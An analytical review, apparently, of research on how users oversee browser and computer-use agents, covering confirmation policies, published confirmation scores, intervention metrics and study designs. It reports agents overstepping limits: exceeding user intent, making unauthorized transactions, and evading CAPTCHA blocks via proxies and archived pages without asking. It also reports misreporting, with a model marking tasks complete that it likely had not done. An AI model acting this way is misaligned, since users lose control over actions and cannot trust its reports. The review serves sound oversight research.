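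Users are also complaining about cost again. Those who complained about tokens in 2025 often paid per token, and flat subscriptions later hid that cost from most users. Perplexity made its Comet browser free for everyone in October 2025, as PPC Land reported. In September 2026, Cubbins reported in *Perplexity just gave paying Comet subscribers another huge reason* (2026) that the company had begun requiring credits for browser control, the part of Comet that makes it an agent, through a service called Computer. Pro subscribers were angry. Some had already complained on Reddit in August that Comet had been "gutted", according to The AI Downside's *‘Comet Has Been Gutted’* (2026), though this account still needs to be checked against the original threads.

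According to *Why Your Perplexity Credits Vanish (and How to Make 10K Last)* (Karo, 2026), as of June the $20-a-month Pro plan came with a one-time bonus of credits, while the $200-a-month Max plan included 10,000 credits every month. Pro subscribers who had used up the bonus had no monthly supply, which explains their anger. When each run uses credits, users also have a reason to ration their attempts, and an agent stuck in a loop can now waste money as well as time. But complaints about a feature moving behind a paywall concern the company's pricing, so researchers coding user complaints should keep them separate from complaints about what the agent did.

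Complaints also depend on what people have come to expect. Karo's *Perplexity Computer, Going Into 2027* (2026) describes a first night with the product in February, when it produced two small apps and four packets of research by dawn. Karo could hardly believe it at the time, but nine months later writes, "Today, I'd complain it took all night." If other users' expectations have risen as quickly, agents could improve a great deal without the number of complaints falling. A team comparing posts from 2025 and 2026 would then need to know what each writer had expected.

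## How users say they supervise agents

Zhang and colleagues also asked people what they did about agents' failures. The answers ranged from writing longer requests to refusing to delegate some tasks. The preprint includes wishes as well as habits. For example, I4's recommendation that "all sensitive operations" should wait for a person's approval was advice to developers. Only a few people reported each practice, and I4 thought that people were still mainly testing agents, so the accounts may not describe routine use. Nobody measured the effort involved, so the descriptions of it here are partly estimates.

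### Before the task

The simplest preparation is a more detailed request. I10's agent couldn't follow an instruction to open a VPN, a service that routes internet traffic through another computer, until the instruction named the program, Clash, and the button to click. But the user has to know the steps, and someone who can name every button could often have clicked them in the same time. I8 drew grid lines over a picture of the screen to help the agent aim, but it still often got one coordinate right and the other wrong. Preparation is more worthwhile for repeated tasks. I6 described setting up one example carefully and then using it as a template.

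Some users limit what the agent can learn about them. One user, I2, used a feature of Xiaomi phones that supplies blank data in place of personal information. This takes little effort at first, but the agent can't arrange deliveries without the user's real address.

Others isolate the agent. I11 used a secondary device to restrict the agent's permissions, and I13 described virtual environments and limiting the agent to one folder to keep other files safe. This takes a spare phone or laptop, or perhaps an evening of setup. Isolation protects the files on the main computer but not the user's online accounts, so an agent signed in to the user's email on a spare laptop can still write to the wrong person.

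I14 limited tokens and how long an operation could run. These limits are quick to set and stop an agent from looping all night, though a tight limit can also end a run that was nearly finished. I4 wanted a maximum payment as well. A token limit doesn't cap purchases, because a run that costs ten cents in tokens can order a $900 laptop. A prepaid card would limit spending in much the same way as a maximum payment.

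The last option is not to delegate, which I2 chose for sensitive business documents. This rules out agent mistakes, but the user has to do the whole task by hand. It also means researchers will record no oversight for the tasks that people trusted agents with least.

### During the run and afterwards

I9 watched the agent closely and stepped in when something looked risky. Watching takes up the user's time for the whole run, which was 27 minutes for a ten-minute job in the earlier hotel example. A user who takes over also has to work out what the agent has already done. I12 wanted a clearly defined signal for when a person is needed, which would let users look away the rest of the time.

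Correcting an agent can take much less effort. The user in thread P3 needed only one sentence to tell an agent that it should have checked Google search, where the information was available. But I10 found it difficult to stop an agent partway, and I1 and I3 wanted to be able to correct one during a run. If the user has to stop the agent and rewrite the request, even a small correction means repeating the whole run.

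This part of the preprint has surprisingly little about checking the agent's results. The effort depends on the task. Opening a hotel's confirmation email takes a minute, but checking forty contact details, like those an agent invented for the user in thread P3, could take as long as finding them by hand. Some OpenClaw users reported going back to checking finished work themselves.

### Wanting to be asked, but not constantly

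I4 wanted the agent to wait for approval before sensitive operations, but to ask only at "critical junctures". A Reddit user quoted by Futurism called Operator "simply too slow" and complained that it "didn't ask for help when it clearly needed to".

These wishes are compatible, since people want a few questions at the right moments, but those moments are hard to choose. Suppose a user asks an agent to update the delivery address saved in a shop account, order one pack of printer paper, and email the receipt to a bookkeeper. The agent needs 30 actions, three of which have lasting effects: saving the address, placing the order, and sending the email.

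Suppose also that the agent gets each of these three actions wrong one time in 20. If the software forces a question before every action, the user is asked about all three. If the agent decides when to ask, assume it asks before 98% of orders and 93% of the other two actions, which matches recent scores published by OpenAI. Assume too that a user who gets three questions overlooks one mistake in five, while a user who gets 30 starts clicking "yes" and overlooks half.

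| When the agent asks | Questions per run | Lasting actions taken without asking, per 100 runs | Mistakes that take effect, per 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before every action | 30 | 0 | 7.5 |
| Before risky actions only | About 3 | 16 | 3.6 |
| Never | 0 | 300 | 15 |

Asking the user before every action covers every risky step, but it lets through about twice as many mistakes as asking three times. With these numbers, it does better only if the user overlooks fewer than about a quarter of the mistakes. The rates of overlooked mistakes are guesses, and only experiments can show how carefully people read repeated requests. Never asking is the worst choice for this task, but it works well for comparing paper prices, where no action has a lasting effect.

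The wording of the question also matters. Users can notice a second pack if the question includes the order details, as in "Order one pack for $8, no subscription, to 12 Mill Road?", but not if it only says "Place the order?" I4 similarly asked for the current context to be displayed "very clearly" when the agent needs a decision.

An agent also can't identify risky actions by their type. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a simple click becomes dangerous if it confirms a deletion. It also warns that the screen can change after an agent reads it and before the agent acts. A confirmation request probably makes this worse, because a price may rise while the agent waits for the user's answer.

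### Product controls and their published scores

Operator followed a version of the middle policy. Willison's *ChatGPT Operator system prompt* quotes its standing instructions, which the security researcher Johann Rehberger obtained. They required the model to ask the user before the final step of any task with outside effects, such as a purchase, a deletion or a message, but not before adding items to a cart. The user would therefore learn about a subscription box ticked while adding an item to the cart only if the model mentioned it in the final question.

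OpenAI still supplies a confirmation policy in GPT-5.5's standing instructions. Developers who build products on the model can customize this policy, according to OpenAI's safety report, the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). Two browser agents that run on the same model may therefore ask for confirmation at different moments, so a study needs to record the product's policy as well as the model.

OpenAI has also published figures on how often its agents ask for confirmation when they should. The *Operator System Card* (2025) reports a test of 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action, in which Operator asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases that called for it, on average. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) added separate figures for the most serious actions, and the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) continued the series.

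| Agent or model | Date | General score | Financial transactions | High-stakes messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | January 2025 | 92% | – | – |
| ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | 91.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 94% | 100% | 98% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 93% | 98% | 99% |

The general score has barely changed in 18 months. The tests may have changed, so small differences between rows mean little. OpenAI also said the figure for ChatGPT agent was too low because the test had wrongly counted many cases as failures. Even so, an agent is still likely to skip some of the questions it should ask. The high scores for payments are more reassuring, although even 98% means one unapproved payment in 50 if the test resembles real use.

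These scores don't count unnecessary confirmation requests, which are half of the users' complaint, so an agent that asked before every click would score 100%. OpenAI tests separately for such requests in ordinary ChatGPT conversations and, oddly, classifies them as deceptive behavior. A useful report on a browser agent would give both the share of necessary confirmations it requested and the number of unnecessary ones per task.

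The Operator card also describes the kinds of mistakes these questions are supposed to prevent. OpenAI ran the model without safeguards on 100 prompts that resembled everyday use and found 13 mistakes. Users could have reversed eight within a few minutes. The other five were harder to undo or possibly severe: an email to the wrong person, two bulk removals of email labels, a wrong item in a food order, and a medication reminder set for the wrong date.

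OpenAI says that confirmations reduced the risk from mistakes by about 90%. This is close to the 92% score, so the estimate may count a mistake as prevented whenever the agent asked for confirmation. That would overstate the reduction, because a user asked to approve the medication reminder would still have to see the date and notice that it was wrong.

How often an agent needs correcting also matters. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond the user's intent in coding tasks, though it rarely did so. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a significant improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol in realistic browsing and office tests, with fewer unauthorized transactions and less data loss. An agent that attempts fewer unwanted purchases does less harm when it fails to ask the user first.

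Operator's watch mode paused the agent when the user became inactive or left the page, and the user could resume the run when they returned. In ChatGPT agent, watch mode stayed on for the rest of the run once the agent had entered a sensitive site. One Reddit poster, P38, wanted a way to supervise in real time. Watch mode provides this, but it can only detect that someone is present, so it would not pause for a user who moves the mouse while talking on the phone.

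I9 wanted agents designed not to collect payment passwords, and Operator met this wish by asking the user to take over when a page required login or payment details. OpenAI also trained Operator to refuse some tasks, including bank transfers and high-stakes decisions, and measured a 94% refusal rate on a synthetic test. I2 had made the same choice about business documents.

### What software developers do

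Dhanorkar and colleagues, whose interviews took place in July and August 2025, give a fuller account of supervision, although it concerns coding agents. They found four forms of oversight work:

- In *a priori control*, developers limit the agent before giving it a task. One listed things that the agent must never delete, while another simply accepted the default settings.
- In *co-planning*, they draft a plan with the agent, split the task into small pieces, and sometimes write the difficult part themselves.
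- In *real-time monitoring*, they follow the agent's log and stop it if it goes wrong. The few who did this mostly glanced at the log or noticed that a run was taking unusually long.
- In *post hoc review*, they check the finished code. They discussed this form the most.

The developers supervised agents more closely when the stakes were higher. One read and approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system. Another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype for a demonstration.

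Users found the code hard to review because they hadn't written it and there was so much of it. After each correction, they also felt they had to review everything again in case the agent had changed something else. Dhanorkar and colleagues describe four shortcuts users took to cope.

The first was to check the agent's plan and assume the agent had followed it. The second was to treat the code as correct if it passed its tests. One developer thought that with good enough tests, people wouldn't need to read the code at all. Many also skimmed the agent's summary for anything odd. They tended to trust the agent most on subjects they knew least about. One developer who had been new to the programming language Go a month earlier shipped a feature in it after reviewing every line and finding that the code "looked legit".

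Much of this probably applies to web tasks. Someone planning a trip can split the task by asking for three hotels first and booking one later. Skimming needs no technical skill, and people may well trust an agent most with tasks they don't understand, such as comparing insurance policies. Repeated review is also a problem on the web, because a user who asks the agent to change a flight date should check that the luggage and seats are still right.

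Relying on the plan is riskier on the web because of the seven o'clock table problem. Web tasks also have no close equivalent to software tests, because no program can check whether a hotel is the one the user had in mind. The hotel's confirmation comes closest. One developer gave two agents the same prompt and felt more confident if they agreed. This could work for research, but with a booking it might produce two reservations.

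The most important difference between coding agents and web agents is when their work takes effect. Agent-written code is usually a draft until the developer accepts it, so a later review can still prevent damage, but a web agent's order takes effect when it is placed. Review after the work is done, the main form of oversight in the developer study, is therefore too late for many purchases and messages, and the confirmation request has to replace it. The contrast isn't absolute, since coding agents have also deleted live databases.

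Users of browser agents may not share the developers' reluctance to watch either. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that the developers could skip monitoring because they gave agents small, quick tasks. More can go wrong in a 25-minute hotel search. Most of the developers also worked for well-resourced companies, so the cost of a failed run mattered little to them. A person paying for credits has more reason to stop a bad run early, if they notice it.

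### Who answers for a mistake

Google tells users of auto browse that they are responsible for its mistakes. Zhang and colleagues write that users often take on the liability themselves, but they quote no participant who does. The closest example is in the developer interviews. One developer let an agent work unsupervised, found that it had made inconsistent technical decisions, and drew a lesson about supervision: "do not completely go hands-off".

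There is a reasonable case for holding users responsible for agents' mistakes. They choose the task and the approval settings, they know best what they want, and they can take simple precautions such as using a prepaid card. If developers had to pay for every mistake, they would probably make agents refuse more tasks and ask more questions, which users already resent.

It is unfair to blame users for overseeing agents badly if effective oversight is infeasible. Passi argues in *Agentic AI has a Human Oversight Problem* that it currently is, for three reasons. The user's goal, the agent's plan and the agent's actions may not match, the agent's work is hard to observe, and judging a decision requires knowing its context. In the office's paper order, for instance, a quantity of two looks normal to anyone who doesn't know that the office needed one.

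In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) make a related argument based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. A user who gives an agent a goal also gives it room to decide how to pursue that goal, and a small mistake can spread quickly through connected systems. Passi and Singh conclude that agents require more than a human in the loop, and they make separate recommendations for the people who build agents and the organizations that deploy them. Passi also co-wrote the developer study, so these three works shouldn't count as independent support for one another.

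Zhang and colleagues also favor sharing the burden. They object that making individual users liable conflicts with the usual standards of product liability, and want designers to provide safe places to practice and stricter checks before irreversible actions. OpenAI's 2023 white paper *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* proposed that at least one "human entity" should be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm, so that someone has a reason to prevent it. The proposal doesn't settle whether that should be the user or the developer.

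Calling manual oversight "infeasible" for every task seems too strong. A person can check one pack, one price and one address if the agent shows them at the right moment. Responsibility should depend on who had a fair chance to prevent the particular mistake. If the agent placed the order without asking, the user had almost no chance, and the developer should bear the loss. The same is true if the approval request showed only "Place the order?", because the designers left out the fact the user needed. If it showed "two packs, $16" and the user approved it, much of the responsibility shifts to the user, though less if this was the thirtieth request in ten minutes. A user who had turned off all approvals accepted some of the risk, but the company chose to offer that setting and decided how clearly to explain it.

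An interviewer studying responsibility therefore needs the exact wording of the confirmation request, the approval setting and the number of earlier requests. Few people will remember these details, so it helps to ask participants to take a screenshot whenever an agent asks for approval.

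## Observing sessions and measuring interventions

A session recording preserves the exact wording of a confirmation request, how long the person took to answer, and which steps they took over. It also captures mistakes the person never noticed and so couldn't report in an interview.

In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025) watched 31 people use an agent for the first time, either Operator or Manus, a general-purpose agent with its own remote computer. Fourteen encountered at least one operational error, such as a website's bot detection blocking the agent. Operator generally froze without showing an error message when this happened, and many participants didn't notice that anything had gone wrong. Others blamed the website, their own computer's security settings, or themselves. One participant, who said "I didn't realize it was failing," could have truthfully reported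 no failures if asked a month later.

Observing sessions also reveals misunderstandings that participants would report as a different problem. When participants wanted slides, Operator repeatedly asked them to press "Take Over" and sign in to Google Slides. Some thought it was asking them to make the slides themselves, and one complained, "you're throwing the job back at me". In an interview, they would probably have said that the agent refused to do the work, but an observer could see that the button was unclear.

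The drawback is that people behave differently when watched. The interviewers regularly asked participants what they thought was happening and what they expected next, and these questions mattered most when the agent had stalled. Such questions draw attention to the screen, and the participants had no other work to do, so people at home probably miss more than these participants did.

### Simulated agents, set tasks and people's own tasks

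In a Wizard-of-Oz study, a researcher does the agent's work. Cheng and colleagues ran one with 20 employees of their own company, Apple. Participants typed requests into a chat window and watched a cursor carry them out on a website. They could press a button to interrupt the "agent". A researcher in another room controlled the cursor, and the team told participants this only at the end. Sessions lasted 90 minutes, according to *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (Liang, Barik and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same four authors and a fifth.

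Ten people looked for holiday homes on Airbnb, and the other ten shopped on Apple's website. The researcher followed a script that included errors and risky steps:

| Type of run | Airbnb | Apple's shop |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous request | A trip to Springfield, of which there are several | Information on "Apple TV", the name of several products |
| Normal | A home in San Diego for two adults and a dog | A yellow iPad with the least storage |
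| Agent gets stuck | A waterfront home under $500 a night; the agent can't find the option and loops | A yellow iPad mini; the agent can't find the color and loops |
| Agent finishes with a mistake | Selects the wrong dates | Selects the wrong warranty |
| Risky step | Paying for the reservation | Opening a chat with customer service |

Cheng and colleagues mention six tasks per person, but their task lists contain five for each website. Only the Airbnb list includes a payment, and only the shop list includes contact with a stranger, so any difference in how people reacted to financial and social risk could come from the websites or the people.

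The main advantage of a simulated agent is that every participant sees the same mistake, whereas a real agent might choose the wrong dates for three people and the right ones for seventeen. But a scripted mistake is only as realistic as its author's idea of how agents fail, and a person moving a mouse doesn't reproduce an agent's delays. Half the participants were also using their employer's shop, which they presumably knew well. That familiarity matters because participants said they would want to follow an agent step by step on an unfamiliar website, even for a low-stakes task.

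Shome and colleagues gave participants real agents and assigned the tasks. In an hour-long video call, each participant had 20 minutes for each of two of these three tasks: planning a three-day holiday, making slides for a ten-minute talk, and deciding how to spend $2,000 on personal or professional development. The agents failed in ways that nobody would have scripted, but the researchers couldn't control which failures each participant encountered. The tasks also mostly ended in a plan or a document, so the study provides little evidence about irreversible actions.

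It does show how much questionnaire answers can differ from what a recording captures. After the tasks, participants filled in the System Usability Scale, which scores a product from 0 to 100.

| Task | Operator | Manus |
|---|---|---|
| Holiday | 88.8 | 78.0 |
| Budget | 84.2 | 71.2 |
| Slides | 69.8 | 90.6 |

Each average comes from only 9 to 13 ratings, so the comparison between the two products is rough. The scores are favorable even though nearly half the participants encountered an operational error. The researchers had deliberately picked tasks that the agents could do, and they suspect that novelty also raised the scores. They would not have learned about the freezing from the scores alone.

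Researchers can also let people bring their own tasks. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues, 2026), 20 people each did 10 set tasks, such as finding a round trip from Phoenix to Miami for at most $2,000, and 10 of their own choice. They worked in their own Chrome browser with CowPilot, an extension that highlights the agent's next action and lets the user allow it, pause the agent or take over. The 400 resulting trajectories make up CowCorpus.

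People who bring their own tasks know what a good result looks like, but they also choose what to attempt. In CowCorpus, about 58% of the chosen tasks were searches for information, such as the price of a Honda SUV. People performed 0.9 steps per task themselves on the chosen tasks and 1.6 on the set tasks. The chosen tasks also took fewer steps, so the agent may have done better on them simply because they were easier.

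CowCorpus was also selective because participants could try each task up to three times and choose which attempt to submit. Most presumably submitted the one that went best, so the collection probably understates how much trouble the agent caused. Participants knew their attempt was meant to be a collaboration, and they earned 50 cents per task however long it took. The agent took about 13 seconds per step on set tasks, so someone in a hurry had a reason to take over even when the agent had made no mistake.

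### What people did with the controls

Many participants in the Apple study pressed the interrupt button, mostly when the agent had made a mistake or was looping. They usually wanted to give it a new instruction. When the agent got stuck looking for a yellow product, one participant wanted to stop it and tell it to ignore the color. This kind of intervention takes little effort, because the person supplies one missing decision and the agent does the rest.

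The people using Operator and Manus had more difficulty. One asked for a pause button in case the agent went "off the rails", and another wanted a stop button. Manus accepted new messages while it was working, but some participants overlooked the invitation to send them or feared that a message would make it lose its progress. Several thought it quicker to start again than to ask for a correction. One had asked the agent to remove a block of text from a slide, which seemed to take longer than creating the other seven slides.

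Participants in the Apple study also described how they would use the agent outside the laboratory, which differed from how they used it in the study. They wanted its actions to be visible at all times, preferably with a differently colored cursor, but generally agreed that they wouldn't watch in detail, since an agent they had to watch closely would save them little time or energy. One called the interrupt button "definitely not enough" for users who are looking elsewhere. Some suggested that the agent should detect whether the user is paying attention. It could then discuss small decisions with a user who is present, or make them alone and report back if the user is absent. In either case, it would leave risky steps to the user.

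Participants wanted to correct mistakes by returning to an earlier step instead of starting over. This is hard if they don't know where the agent went wrong. One participant suggested that the agent mention the alternatives it had passed over. Another wanted a tree of the agent's decisions, so that a user could point to a branch and tell the agent to continue from there.

Participants gave their most specific reactions to the risky runs. One found it "a bit scary" that the agent might start a voice call with customer service, and expected it to ask first whether this was a good time. Another wanted no questions until the last click before a purchase. Reactions to actual events are more useful than general preferences because the participant has just seen what the agent was about to do.

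Cheng and colleagues labelled 612 quotations from the transcripts by design theme. A second author reviewed 103 of them and would have labelled 19 differently, but after discussion, the second author and the original coder agreed that only one label was wrong. Because the second author was checking existing labels, this is weaker evidence that the labels are reliable than separate coding would have been.

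Cheng and colleagues don't report a more useful number, which is how many of the 20 participants noticed the error before the agent announced that the task was complete. The script gave every participant a run that finished with the wrong dates or the wrong warranty. Participants said that errors could easily go unnoticed, but this is an opinion and doesn't measure how well they supervised the agent. The video recordings probably show how many noticed. Experiments on error detection are designed to measure this.

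### Marking the steps afterwards

Researchers can also have users review an agent's work after the run. For *BrowserArena*, Anupam, Brown and colleagues (2025) recruited people through Prolific, a website for paid study participants, and asked each for a task that required clicking through websites. Two agents attempted each task, running on different models chosen at random from five. Participants then received an animated recording of each run with the agent's stated goal for every step. They marked each step correct or incorrect, explained what was wrong, and voted for the better agent. System outages, logging problems and invalid responses reduced the data to 109 tasks from 98 people.

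This method produces a judgment on every step, including those that a live observer would have missed while looking at something else. But the participants couldn't intervene, so their marks don't show what they would have noticed or stopped during the run. They also judged each step against the agent's own goal. If the diner asked for seven o'clock but the agent set itself the goal of selecting nine, clicking on nine would count as correct.

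Software grouped the comments into recurring problems, and the team examined three of these with larger sets of tasks. The first was CAPTCHAs, tested with 220 tasks on the travel site Expedia, which reliably blocked the agents. Most models tried a direct link, a Google search or a new tab. OpenAI's o4-mini also tried public proxies (servers that fetch a page on someone else's behalf) and copies in the Internet Archive. Anupam and colleagues treat this variety as a strength. A user might find these actions unexpected and might have preferred to be asked first, since an archived page can show last year's prices.

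The second problem was pop-up banners. DeepSeek-R1 was the only one of the five models that couldn't process screenshots. In 80 tasks on the BBC's website, it never detected the privacy banner, yet it marked its tasks as complete more often than any other model. Anupam and colleagues conclude that R1 misleads users, which goes further than the evidence. R1 worked from a list of the page's elements, and a banner that covers the screen doesn't necessarily hide the text from such a model, so R1 may have completed some of those tasks.

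R1 also came first in the users' votes, but the ranking is imprecise because only 109 comparisons were spread over ten pairs of models. Still, users who had just gone through the steps one by one often preferred an agent that couldn't see the page they were looking at.

The third problem was agents going straight to a web address when a search would have been quicker. This was rare in the follow-up test with 100 trivia questions, so a complaint that stands out in users' comments may be uncommon under other conditions or depend on the kind of task.

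The team also asked new people to compare the two agents on 25 of the tasks. The majority agreed with the original vote 63.2% of the time. That percentage matches 12 out of 19 but no whole number out of 25, so it probably leaves out some tasks. Individual raters agreed with each other 57.6% of the time. Without ties, agreement with the original vote rose to 100% and agreement between raters rose to 83%. People mostly agreed on which agent was better but disagreed on whether the difference was large enough to matter, a judgment users must also make before stepping in.

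### Four measures of intervention

Shome and colleagues propose that developers measure how often users must pause, correct or redirect an agent, how long they need to recover from a failure, and how often the agent fails to recognize that it is stuck. They report no figures for these measures. Guo and colleagues define four measures precisely enough to calculate.

They treat an intervention as an unbroken run of steps that the person performs. The measures are then:

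- **Frequency:** the number of interventions divided by the number of all steps.
- **Intensity:** the number of steps by the person divided by the number of steps by the agent.
- **Position:** for each step by the person, its number in the sequence divided by the total number of steps, averaged over all such steps.
- **Handback rate:** the share of interventions after which the agent performs at least one more step.

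Suppose an agent needs ten steps to book a restaurant table. The agent is about to accept a nine o'clock table, so the user goes back to the list of times (step 4) and selects half past seven (step 5). The agent fills in the form, and the user clicks "Reserve" (step 10).

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 2 interventions / 10 steps | 0.2 |
| Intensity | 3 steps by the person / 7 by the agent | 0.43 |
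| Position | (0.4 + 0.5 + 1.0) / 3 | 0.63 |
| Handback rate | 1 of 2 interventions | 0.5 |

For a person with several tasks, Guo and colleagues add up the steps and interventions from all of them before dividing, so longer tasks count for more.

These measures can mislead. In the example, the average position of 0.63 falls just after step 6, when the user was doing nothing. The average can also be the same for someone who always steps in halfway and someone who steps in at the beginning and the end. The handback rate counts the final click as a failure to return control, although there was nothing left to hand back.

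A product's design can also determine these measurements. Chrome's auto browse requires users to press the buy button themselves. A user who does nothing else in a ten-step purchase has a frequency of 0.1, a position of 1.0 and a handback rate of 0. These values make the user appear to wait until the end and then refuse to give back control, when they are only following Google's rules.

These measures miss much of manual oversight. They don't record when a user watches the agent, or reads a suggestion carefully and allows it. They also don't seem to record when a user pauses the agent to look around and then lets it continue. The participant who wanted to tell the agent to ignore the color yellow would have changed the outcome without performing a step on the page. A study should count pauses, approvals, refusals and new instructions separately.

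The number of steps also depends on the agent's design. If a newer agent combines ten clicks into four model calls, and the log counts each call as a step, the frequency for one intervention rises from 0.1 to 0.25 per step even though the user did the same thing. Interventions per task or per minute are easier to compare between products.

Even the published figures aren't always comparable. The formula for intensity divides the person's steps by the agent's, but the caption to the dataset's statistics describes it as the percentage of all actions taken by the person. For the restaurant booking, the first definition gives 43% and the second gives 30%.

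### Reasons for stepping in, and four styles

Participants in CowCorpus also explained why they had intervened, in notes after each task and in answers to open questions. Guo and colleagues found these reasons:

- The agent made a mistake or got stuck. In one case it chose a location filter before it had finished searching for the product.
- The agent was heading for something the person didn't want. Sometimes it ignored a stated condition, such as shoes under $100. Sometimes the person hadn't stated one, and realized only on seeing the agent's choice of toothpaste that the brand mattered.
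- The website was too difficult for the agent, because of a drop-down menu, a CAPTCHA or a page that didn't load fully.

A few people also stopped the agent before anything had gone wrong, particularly if an earlier attempt at the same task had failed. The toothpaste example shows why recordings are useful, because in a later interview the person might blame the agent even though the request had left the choice open. Guo and colleagues give no count for each reason.

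They then grouped the 20 people into four styles based on their scores on the four measures. *Takeover* users step in rarely and late, then tend to finish the task themselves. *Hands-on* users step in often and share control with the agent. *Collaborative* users step in earlier and selectively, and consistently hand control back. *Hands-off* users let the agent work alone.

The sorting method, k-means, groups people with similar scores, but the researchers choose the number of groups beforehand. If set to four, it returns four groups even if people differ only gradually. Guo and colleagues call the groups "distinct and stable" and say that the patterns are consistent across tasks, but they report no test of this. They could easily test it with their own data by sorting people once by the ten set tasks and again by the ten chosen tasks, then checking how many end up in the same group.

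The 20 participants were divided into four groups, some of which were probably much smaller than the average of five people. In discussing their training data, Guo and colleagues mention 131 steps for the Takeover group and 296 for the Hands-on group. The average participant's 20 tasks contained about 157 steps, 132 of them taken by the agent. Unless the team discarded many steps while preparing the data, the Takeover group had roughly one member and the Hands-on group two or three.

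By the same reasoning, the 1,498 steps in the whole prepared dataset, which excludes the Hands-off group, correspond to about ten people. The other ten or so would then be Hands-off users. Guo and colleagues write in one place that these users rarely intervene and in another that their data contain no interventions. If about half the participants really went through 20 tasks without once taking over, this would be a more important result than the differences among the other half. Position and handback rate also can't be calculated for someone with no interventions, and the paper doesn't explain what values were used to sort these users.

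The total amount of human work is uncertain too. Guo and colleagues report 2,748 steps by the agent and 1,476 by people. Their averages per task, multiplied by 200 tasks of each kind, give these totals:

| | Set tasks | Chosen tasks | Total | Reported total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's steps | 200 × 7.1 = 1,420 | 200 × 6.1 = 1,220 | 2,640 | 2,748 |
| People's steps | 200 × 1.6 = 320 | 200 × 0.9 = 180 | 500 | 1,476 |

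The agent's totals roughly match, but the reported human total is nearly three times what the averages imply. People performed about 35% of all steps based on the totals, or about 16% based on the averages, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Discarded attempts probably aren't the reason, because including them would have raised the agent's total as well. Perhaps the larger number includes scrolls or keystrokes that the team later merged into single steps. Until the logs are recounted, the 1,476 figure isn't a reliable measure of how much work supervision takes.

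### Predicting when a person will step in

An agent that could predict when its user was about to intervene could ask for input only then. Guo and colleagues trained two open models to predict interventions from the screenshot, the page's structure, the earlier steps and the agent's proposed action. They report that accuracy improved by 61.4% to 63.4%.

These are percentage points, and accuracy started very low. Before training, the larger model, Gemma 27B, predicted an intervention at almost every step and was right 23.9% of the time. After training it was right 85.3% of the time. But people intervened at only 37 of the 251 test steps, so a program that never predicts an intervention would also be right 85.3% of the time. The trained model predicted 16 interventions and was correct about eight, so it missed the other 29.

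Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, given two examples and no special training, identified 21 of the 37 interventions but also raised 74 false alarms. Whether that is useful depends on how much harm a missed intervention would do, so it would suit someone transferring money better than someone looking up a car.

Guo and colleagues prefer a timing score of their own, which penalizes false alarms more heavily the further they come before the real intervention:

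score = σ(hit − 0.2 × sum of squared distances) / σ(1)

Here σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), *hit* is 1 if the model predicts the intervention at the right step and 0 otherwise, and each distance is the number of steps between a false alarm and the intervention. The trained Gemma model scored 0.303, barely above the untrained Claude Sonnet 4, at 0.293. Under the formula, a model that never predicts an intervention should score σ(0) / σ(1), or about 0.68, because it has no hits and no false alarms. Its published score is 0, so the team must have applied a further rule.

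The team built the smaller of its two models into a new version of the agent, PlowPilot, which asks the user only when the model predicts an intervention. It invited the original 20 participants back, and four came. They repeated the procedure and rated PlowPilot on six seven-point scales. The ratings averaged 26.5% higher than those for the old agent.

Guo and colleagues say that they compared the four people's ratings with the same people's earlier ones, but at least one average is inconsistent with this. On whether the agent made them faster, the old agent averaged 4.05 and the new one averaged 5.25. Four whole-number ratings can't average 4.05, but 20 can. The old score therefore seems to come from all the participants, and the new one only from the four who were willing to come back.

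Users were supposed to check every step the old agent took, while the new one mostly left them alone. Any real improvement may therefore also have a simpler explanation, which is that people liked being asked less, regardless of whether the questions came at the right moments. Guo and colleagues attribute the gain solely to the predictions. To show this, they would need to compare their agent with one that asks equally often but at random moments. Twenty people using both versions in random order would be enough for a first answer.

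### When few interventions are a bad sign

A low intervention frequency does not necessarily mean that an agent is good. If three people each give an agent 20 bookings and each step in twice, their intervention frequencies are the same, even if the agent performed better for some of them than for others.

| Person | Mistakes by the agent | Mistakes corrected | Mistakes that went through |
|---|---|---|---|
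| A | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 10 | 2 | 8, seen and accepted |
| C | 10 | 2 | 8, never seen |

If their bookings have the same number of steps, all three users have the same intervention frequency, but for different reasons. A has a good agent, B trusts the agent with details and doesn't mind a table at half past seven, and C was reading the news instead of watching the agent. A developer could therefore reduce interventions by improving the agent, but also by making its mistakes harder to see.

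To tell A from the others, a researcher has to count the agent's mistakes in the recordings, including those nobody corrected. B and C are harder to tell apart. A log of whether the agent's window was in front helps a little, although a person can look at a window without reading it. Researchers can learn more by asking right after each task, "Did the agent do anything you didn't want?" and comparing the answer with the recording, because B will mention the table at half past seven and C won't.

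Some people see a mistake and still do nothing, either because they don't know how to stop the agent or because they expect a correction to make things worse, as some users of Manus did. They look like B in the log but are much less satisfied. A follow-up question about why they let the mistake pass would identify them.

The most useful figure is therefore the share of mistakes that led to an intervention, which is two out of two for A and two out of ten for B and C. Interventions when the agent was doing nothing wrong should be counted separately. Both figures depend on what counts as a mistake, and the raters in BrowserArena often disagreed about how much a difference mattered. At least two people should independently mark the mistakes in the recordings, and the participant should be consulted too, since only the participant knows whether dinner at half past seven was acceptable.

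## Testing whether supervision catches mistakes

Users say their main safeguard against an agent's mistakes is watching it and checking its work, but this only protects them if they notice the mistakes. Researchers can measure how often users notice them by using runs whose mistakes are already known. They either plant errors, for example by making the agent book Saturday instead of Friday, or select real runs that went wrong, and mix these with runs that went right. Participants then supervise or review the runs using different displays, and the researchers record which runs they stop, how long they take and how confident they are.

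Planted errors can be the same for every participant, like the scripted mistakes in the Apple study. *Task-State Governance* (2026) compared two interfaces for supervising GUI agents by replaying the same page events, agent steps and errors in both, so that only the participants' responses could differ.

### Detection, false alarms and cost

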